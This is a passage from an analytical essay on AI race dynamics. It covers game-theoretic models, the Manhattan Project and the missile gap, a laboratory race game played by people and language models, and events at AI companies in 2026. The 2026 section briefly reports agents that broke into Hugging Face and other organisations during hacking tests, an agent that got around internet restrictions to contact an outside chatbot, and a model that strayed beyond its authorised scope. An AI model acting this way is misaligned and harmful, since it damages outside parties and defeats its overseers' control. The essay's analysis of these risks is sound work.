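Higher enmity raises the danger in every row. Information has a less consistent effect. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, but at an enmity of 0.5 it is lower when they know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own. The present race is closer to full knowledge than to total ignorance because tests of AI models are published, although companies keep some models private.

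Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises that risk from 0% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging groups to merge and lowering enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries.

The percentages depend heavily on µ, which nobody knows how to measure for AGI. At µ = 4, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 0%, 8% or 23% chance of disaster, depending on what they know, instead of 50%, 67% or 67%. The model shows that the belief is most dangerous when corner-cutting can decide who wins, but it doesn't predict a 67% chance of disaster from a real race.

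A team with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, so it would accept even certain disaster rather than lose. At an enmity of 1, a team sure of winning would already accept any risk short of certain disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1 but exclude them, saying only that they are beyond the scope of their paper.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to examine a "windfall clause", which would commit the winner to donating a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the teams value those donations as much as their own success, pledging half the prize halves their effective enmity. With two teams, µ = 1, everyone's capability known and an initial enmity of 1, that would lower the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

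But the promise has to be credible, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce it. Competitors who fully accept the winner-take-all belief have the least reason to trust such a promise, even though they would gain the most from it.

### Four worlds for two governments

Governments may not be able to choose their safety level as finely as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give each of two states only two options. A state can race, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes that risk but slows it down. They estimated the 15% from surveys of AI researchers.

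A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at W = 1 the winner takes everything. The harm from a catastrophe is C, which can be larger than 1. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states, whether each one races or pauses, and σ, which Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. In their formulas σ works more like luck, because one of the two states always wins and a larger σ makes capability and speed matter less.

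Depending on these numbers, the states find themselves in one of four strategic "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both pause because the possible catastrophe outweighs anything they could gain by racing.
- In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the one behind races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race, even if they recognise that the race may ruin them. This world includes the well-known prisoner's dilemma.

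Armstrong and colleagues' scale can already represent a very bad catastrophe as a low enmity, so allowing C to be larger than 1 is less of a departure from their model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Converting the new payoffs to the old scale gives e = W/(1 + C). With W = 1, a catastrophe cost of 4 is the same as an enmity of 0.2.

The conversion also makes the thresholds easier to compare. For two equally capable states and σ = 0.1, the appendix's formulas give Safe Harmony when enmity is below about 0.10, Preemption when it is above about 0.39, and Trust in between. In terms of W and C, if W = 1, the states pause together without needing any trust when C is above about 8.9, and always race when C is below about 1.6. If W = 0.7, these thresholds fall to about 5.9 and 0.8.

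The beliefs in the top and bottom rows of the earlier table would therefore lead to different outcomes. Two governments with 90% confidence in each of the three links have an enmity of about 0.67, so both race. With 50% confidence in each link, their enmity would be about 0.16, so both could pause if they trusted each other. The risk is 15% in both cases, and the governments may dislike each other just as much.

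More luck makes pausing easier. At σ = 0.2, the boundaries move to about 0.32 and 0.57. The less confident governments would now pause without any trust, but the confident ones would still race.

When one state has a clear lead, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the lead is 0.2, slightly more than a state gains by racing instead of pausing. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, because it would probably win anyway. The state behind would race, because catching up would be worth the added danger.

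These results are sensitive to the assumed 15% risk from racing. If the risk were 50%, two equal states with σ = 0.1 would each prefer to pause as long as the other did, even at an enmity of 1, so both would have reason to keep an agreement to pause. (This result accounts for riskier races also being faster in the model.) But neither would pause while the other raced, unless its enmity was close to 0.

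Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising, which would move states towards a pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Joe Biden's executive order on AI and the international summit at Bletchley Park. But the government actions they list come from 2023 and 2024, and Bessent's more recent remarks about China suggest that some officials also put W very high. Since e depends on both W and C, growing concern about catastrophe doesn't lead to restraint if the fear of losing grows just as quickly.

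### When the rival will deploy anyway

In Tan's (2026) model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a more severe potential disaster does nothing to discourage two competitors from deploying AGI.

The first to deploy AGI pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe and has value V. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each competitor D. The competitor that waits receives a share, S, of the value of a safe AGI, but it suffers the disaster too. The two options are worth:

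- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- waiting while the rival deploys: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares them. Tan sets S close to 0 because he assumes that the first competitor to reach AGI will dominate everyone else. Each competitor then prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, that AGI is 80% likely to be safe and that a disaster causes a loss of 20. Each competitor would rather deploy first if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these numbers the "suicide region", where competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens the region. If the loss is 200 instead of 20, the upper number rises to 51.25 and the lower one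 stays at 1.25.

Tan's result follows from assuming that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In the acceptable-risk formula, q therefore always equals the competitor's own risk, p. Deploying is worth 1 − p and waiting is worth (1 − p)(1 − e), so deploying is better at any risk short of certain disaster, even if e is tiny. The winner-take-all belief makes deploying more tempting, but the result depends mainly on the assumption about the rival.

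The assumption is reasonable if the rival is about to use a finished system, but much less so years earlier, when one side's restraint could affect the other's plans. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the players decide before the race whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

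Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear war. A country that decides not to launch a first strike can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so making war more destructive gives it more reason to wait. In the AGI race he describes, waiting gives a country no protection.

A developer has an even stronger incentive to deploy if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the cost of a disaster, D, multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of safety. If D is 20, and a developer thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, the premium is 2. That exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the developer would deploy even if AGI were worthless to it. Both sides could believe they are the more careful one, but at least one of them would be wrong.

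Three changes would alter the result. If both sides shared the value of a safe AGI equally, neither would gain by deploying first. In the example above, promising the loser about 44% of the value would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two competitors together. A large penalty only for whoever deployed an uncertified system would also help, because it wouldn't cancel out. Tan admits that nobody could post enough money to cover human extinction, so this works better for smaller disasters. Finally, if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was years away from AGI, the leader could take its time. But a competitor that saw its rival getting close could rush out an unsafe system.

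As Tan says, his model is consistent with the United States and China speeding up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about existential risk. But the speed-up would also make sense if the people in charge thought the danger was small, as Andreessen did. The suicide region describes competitors who know that deployment is a bad bet, and faster development alone doesn't show that anyone was in that position.

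### The prize and the shared danger

Externalities alone can make competitors race too fast, even if the prize doesn't depend on speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this effect from the desire to win. The model has three companies competing for a commercial prize, rather than states competing for world domination.

Each of the three companies decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan compares several situations, including one in which a rule sets the same share for all three companies.

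| Situation | Months the period lasts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, speed counts twice as much towards the prize | 14.6 | 81% |
| Racing, main case | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, speed counts half as much | 29.4 | 49% |
| No reward for speed | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all companies | 69 | 6% |

When speed counts half as much towards the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third, even though AI is itself no safer. Companies gain less by arriving early, so they go more slowly, and safety research has more time to produce results. A belief about how much a lead is worth changes the danger in this model more than many direct safety measures do. Making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, while leaving them free to race, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%.

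Gan attributes to the contest about 65% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and a common rule. This figure averages two estimates, because the contest's share depends on which problem he removes first. Removing the contest first, as in the table, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which would make the contest responsible for nearly all the danger. If he instead starts by making each company count all the harm its own research adds, and leaves the contest in place, the chance falls to 33%.

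Even this figure depends on how dangerous AI is. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. If the chance is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the failure to count harm to the others becomes the larger cause. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, which partly guarantees that the contest will look important.

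The contest in Gan's main case is far from winner-take-all. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, up from one third without the lead. A government that thinks a lead of a few months decides the whole contest has a much stronger incentive to hurry. Gan's results for companies probably understate how much that government's beliefs matter, although we can't estimate by how much from his model.

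The companies also can't solve the problem by acting individually. If one adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow down only partly, cutting the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of the one achieved when the rule binds all three.

### When competitors can watch each other and respond

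Companies in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it, but real competitors can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens.

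Unlike Tan, they find that a larger risk of disaster can encourage restraint. In their pacing strategy, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier.

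In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint works because a firm that stops can reduce the danger, whereas in Tan's model waiting only changes who causes the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also compete for a different prize, a continuous flow of profits that neither firm ever secures for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together. A leader can let its rival catch up because it loses only some profit. It would find waiting much harder if it believed that being overtaken meant permanent subjugation.

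Fudenberg and Koh built their model for firms, but they say its results might also apply to the United States and China. How well the model fits the two countries depends partly on whether their governments see AI as an ongoing competition or a contest with a single winner.

Hidden progress also makes pacing harder, because a firm that can build up capabilities before its rival notices can gain a bigger lead by breaking the pattern. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar problem. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm in the model wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

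An agreement between countries depends on how quickly each could detect and answer a secret advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a country that breaks out would need a lead at least as long as a critical window to gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties are therefore strongest if a short lead is decisive.

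The warning time can also shrink while both countries obey the agreement, because their computing power keeps growing during a pause and a country that cheated could make the same progress sooner. More monitoring could make up for the shorter warning, but it costs money, and both countries may eventually decide that the agreement is no longer worth it.

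## What decision-makers did when they feared losing a race

In the models, competitors who dread a rival's victory accept more danger to prevent it, but there is little evidence on whether real competitors do the same. Governments rarely write down the chance of disaster they would tolerate, and people who fear a rival usually have other reasons to hurry, such as curiosity, ambition or a bigger budget. The best-known cases are also dramatic, so they may not be typical.

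The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, comes closest to a direct test. Its scientists feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and for a while some of them also feared the bomb might destroy the world. One of their leaders reportedly gave a figure for the risk of destroying the world that he would have accepted to keep Germany from getting the bomb first.

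### Compton's three in a million

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would produce heat unprecedented on Earth, which in theory could start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the planet. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, and they discussed it in secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's later recollection that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

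The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a 1959 magazine feature that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account.

If continuing guaranteed that the Americans would get the bomb and stopping guaranteed a Nazi victory, the acceptable risk would equal enmity (e). Compton's threshold would then imply an e of about 0.000003. In the earlier table of invented numbers, the government that was 90% confident in each of the first three links of the winner-take-all belief had an e of about 0.67, including the ordinary harm of coming second. That government would accept more than 200,000 times as much risk as Compton said he would.

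Stopping would not have made a Nazi victory certain. If Compton thought it would raise the chance of one by ten percentage points, his threshold implies an e of about 0.00003, which is still tiny. He called Nazi rule slavery, but he thought the end of mankind would be incomparably worse.

Ord points out that a German bomb would have carried the same danger. If Germany was going to explode one anyway, stopping the American project would have protected nobody, as in Tan's model of two competitors who both deploy. Compton's threshold of three in a million makes sense only if he thought the Germans might fail or could be warned, or if he refused to run the risk himself.

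It is also doubtful that anyone used this threshold at the time. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in the 1970s that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". He also told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that it never occurred to him that the first test would set the atmosphere on fire. Buck published the figure 17 years after the discussions, in her own paraphrase. Horgan retells it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

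The physics makes Bethe's version more plausible. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists compared the energy a reaction in the air would release with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses were always larger. This kind of calculation shows whether the reaction could keep going and by what margin, but it doesn't naturally produce a probability just under three in a million.

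Buck's article is therefore weak evidence that Compton applied a numerical limit in 1942. The two accounts are better evidence of his values, since in both he refuses to accept even a small chance of extinction to beat Hitler. But he said this after the war, when he risked nothing by saying it and it made the project look responsible.

Fear of losing can also make people too quick to conclude that there is no danger. Ord credits the Manhattan Project team with taking seriously Teller's worry that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and with putting top scientists on it. But secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists wanted the bomb for their country, so they were vulnerable to motivated thinking. A year after the first test, the 1946 report on the question still ended by calling further work "highly desirable".

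Ord compares these calculations with those for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form. The explosion was three times as large as predicted. The designers had spent much longer on this calculation than their predecessors had on Teller's problem, and they knew more about fusion. A competitor afraid of losing might therefore run more risk than it intends, even if its official limit is very low.

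The Germans had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Inside Science says Germany had mostly given up on the bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, so the episode is poor evidence that fear of disaster held anyone back.

### Rotblat leaves and the project continues

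Fear of Germany did much to start work on the atomic bomb. In a memorandum that launched the British programme, the exiled physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued that no practical shelter would protect people from a German bomb. They thought the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, so Britain should start building one at once, even if it never meant to attack with it.

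Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew. Germany had committed itself politically early on, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But racing also slightly accelerated the German programme, because the Germans saw signs of the American work. They never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging Franklin Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

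Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, thought the atomic bomb project should stop once there was no longer a threat of a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year, it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

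Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed in building a bomb. His colleagues could not easily have debated his reasons, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. The chief had a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying for the Soviets, though he conceded that it was worthless. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

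Rotblat says that among the scientists with moral doubts, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most of the scientists, he says, had no such doubts and left it to others to decide how their work would be used. He was recalling conversations from forty years earlier, and he plainly disagreed with the people he was describing.

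The first test took place on 16 July 1945, less than seven months after he left. Fear of Germany is therefore a better explanation for why the scientists began than for why they continued. By then the project had enormous resources, the United States still wanted to end the war with Japan, and Groves saw the Soviet Union as a rival. This suggests that a race may continue after the reason for starting it disappears. It doesn't show that the scientists would have accepted a high risk of extinction without a German threat, because by 1945 the leading physicists no longer believed that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

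### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was gaining a dangerous lead. Late that year the CIA projected that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, while Air Force intelligence projected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

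American agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but the forecasts were still far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the numbers of launchers in an estimate approved in February 1960 with the numbers the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
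| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts based the low end on one Soviet missile factory and the high end on two, and did not know that the Soviets had decided to build very few of their first model. There were hints that the forecast was too high. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by the time it met in August. In February 1960 the CIA analyst Roland Inlow reported that nobody had identified any ICBM launch sites.

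Nikita Khrushchev made the error worse by boasting in 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, a claim that CIA papers accepted as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

Beliefs about what the Soviets wanted also affected the missile estimates. The Air Force's intelligence chief argued that they were seeking decisive military superiority, not just the ability to deter an attack. The other agencies thought that cost and uncertainty would keep the Soviets from building a force large enough to win a nuclear war without unacceptable damage to themselves. The Air Force, which had the more alarming view of Soviet aims, forecast far more missiles for 1963 than the other agencies did. It also stood to gain from high estimates, as did John F. Kennedy and other Democrats who accused the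 Eisenhower administration of falling behind. The Arms Control Association says it is hard to be sure of their motives.

In 1961, better intelligence, including satellite photographs, removed most of the uncertainty about the number of Soviet launchers. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate from that September, cut the figure to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still put it at about 50. A later estimate in the department's records confirmed that the Soviets had stopped at four launchers for their first long-range missile model.

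The United States had been building missiles throughout the supposed gap and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union in that period. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. Early in 1961, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* counted ten American Atlas ICBMs, 60 shorter-range Thor missiles in Britain, and 45 Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, some of which were still being installed. Two submarines were on patrol with 16 Polaris missiles each, and the Navy planned to have nine submarines and 144 missiles at sea by the end of 1963.

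Time called the land-based missiles "painfully vulnerable to attack". Vulnerable missiles can make a crisis more dangerous, because their owner may feel pressure to fire them before an enemy destroys them. The submarines were much harder to find, so they reduced this pressure. The build-up therefore had mixed effects on the risk of war. It is hard to say how much of the build-up was due to the supposed gap, because American spending on strategic weapons had been high since 1956, before the Soviet missile test, according to Wohlstetter (1974).

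Wohlstetter also objects to using the episode as proof that governments always exaggerate a rival's strength. He says the overestimate lasted about three years, and that the United States then spent much longer underestimating how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. The agencies were also right about some Soviet weapons in 1961. Their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, barely changed when better evidence arrived.

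The missile gap shows that a country can be ahead while many of its leaders sincerely believe it is falling behind. Satellites could settle the question because launch sites are large and stay in one place. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so a mistaken fear of being overtaken in AI could last longer.

### A race in the laboratory

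Experiments can show how people behave when they have no army, career or ideology at stake. The researchers Domingos and Han designed a game in which two players run competing AI companies. In each round, each player secretly chooses either safe development, which moves their company forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more money that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one.

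The company that is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faces no setback and keeps its small earnings from each round.

Under these rules, a player who follows one policy throughout can expect the following payoffs over nine rounds, the average length of a race.

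| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, a player does better by copying the rival, much as governments do in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Trust. But players can mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes restraint harder. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival that is always safe wins the whole prize, at a 10% risk of losing everything. That player gets about 99 on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

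*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for 341 people and compares them with those of language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. A theoretical model of which strategies would spread predicted that unsafe play would fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people in those two conditions.

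People responded more to each other, and were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis and need confirming, but the one for players who had fallen behind matches what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for weaker teams that know only their own capability.

The language models differed greatly in how often they played unsafe in the early rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so in 17% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Individual people varied widely, but most of the models repeated a few patterns. Every Claude Opus 5 game followed one of two patterns, both starting with a safe move by each side.

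A low rate of unsafe play doesn't prove that a model is cautious. When Pham and colleagues tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. Its play also changed depending on which letter stood for the safe move. They did not report the same test of understanding for the seven models above. Domingos and Han are co-authors of the paper, so it isn't an independent check of their game.

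The game shows that people will often gamble for a large prize, but it can't show how much the winner-take-all structure contributes, because the prize was always 100. A test of the belief would need to compare that prize with a smaller or more evenly shared one. An unsafe winner in the game ruined only itself, but an AI disaster would harm the loser too, which might make people more careful or might make holding back seem pointless.

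### AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

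The new condition is unusually clear evidence that fear of falling behind can weaken a safety commitment, but it doesn't show that Anthropic holds the full winner-take-all belief. A company might refuse to stop alone because it expects to lose customers, or because it thinks a more careless competitor would take its place. In Gan's model, slowing down alone also leaves most of the danger in place.

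The companies then showed more restraint than the policy change might suggest. The attack that alarmed Amodei took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

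On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

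OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them that involved tools (Press Trust of India 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

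These decisions slowed the companies down, so fear of losing did not override every other concern. But they followed accidents that had already harmed or alarmed outsiders, and a company in that position has to think about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation as well as disaster. The two companies were also in trouble at the same time, so each had less to lose by slowing down. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

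A company can pause for a few weeks after an accident without giving up the race. A company staying paused while a competitor overtook it would be stronger evidence against the models' prediction. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so its second pause could become such a case if those safeguards take long enough to build.

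## Would the first to AGI pull away from its rivals?

The winner-take-all belief begins with the claim that the first developer to build AGI would gain a lead its rivals couldn't close. So far, competitors have usually matched the best AI model within months. People who expect AGI to be different think the first developer to automate AI research would pull away.

### How a few months could become a large gap

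A company can hire only so many good AI researchers. If an AI system could do their work, the company could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the workforce of each leading American laboratory, counting AI systems, will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rises by about 15 points a year, so a developer four months behind the leader trails by about 5 points. If the leader automates its research and improves ten times as fast, it gains 50 points in the next four months. A follower that keeps to its old pace gains 5, so it ends up 50 points behind. That gap is larger than the roughly 41 points between GPT-4 (2023)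 and GPT-6 Astra (2026) on Epoch's figures.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower doesn't speed up.

| Follower's pace once the leader is ten times as fast | Gap after four months |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 points |
| Five times as fast | 30 points |
| Ten times as fast | 5 points |

In the last row, the lag shrinks from four months to about 12 days because the follower covers 5 points much sooner. A follower could speed up early if its own AI already did part of its research, or if it could buy access to the leader's AI.

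Even in the first row, the follower is still exactly four months behind. It has just reached the score at which the leader sped up. If it can also automate its research at that point, the gap stops growing at 50 points. If the leader later hits a limit, the follower reaches the same limit four months afterwards.

A faster pace alone therefore doesn't make a small lead impossible to close. The leader would also need an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same stage, such as more chips, or would have to use its four-month lead to stop the follower.

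### Could progress feed on itself?

The example assumes a single jump in speed, but an intelligence explosion would keep accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many researchers start from a simple equation for how fast an AI system's ability, A, improves:

rate of improvement = k·Aʳ

Here k is a constant, and r describes how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. At r = 1, ability grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. The percentage growth rate falls over time if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1, in which case ability in the model becomes infinite at a definite date.

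In the same equation, r determines whether a lead grows. Suppose two developers follow the equation exactly, one four months behind the other. If r is below 1, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks until it hardly matters. If r is 1, the advantage stays the same, and if r is above 1, it grows. For example, if r is 2 and the leader's capability would become infinite after a year, the leader starts out a third more capable than the follower. It is twice as capable after eight months and five times as capable after eleven, although the follower is still four months behind.

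Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real curve to go vertical, and he thinks the usual equation makes such growth look too easy. AI improves in rounds, in which a developer finds an improvement, builds it into a new system, and uses that system to find the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and proves that a curve can go vertical only if this time shrinks quickly towards zero. If a round always takes at least a day, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't go vertical.

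Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, depends on what is being improved. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. If a leader needs two months per round, a follower four months behind is two rounds behind. If the leader shortens each round to a week, the same four-month gap is about 17 rounds. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would also help a rival government judge how much a short lead matters.

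Toby Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. Growth would accelerate as machines replaced people, settle at a very fast exponential rate once rounds of improvement couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. The leader's percentage advantage would stop growing in the second phase and shrink in the third. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that AI improving itself probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

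### Returns to research and the need for chips

Whether growth accelerates depends partly on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed the same. More efficient software would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would make the software more efficient still. Progress would accelerate if doubling the total research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. They argue that the returns to research could be high enough for this to happen.

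Davidson and Houlden modelled what would follow in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. The two papers don't independently support the idea, because both draw heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

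In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) argues that people who predict runaway growth in machine intelligence haven't justified their assumptions about growth. One reason he gives is that ideas usually get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that, to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, and notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess.

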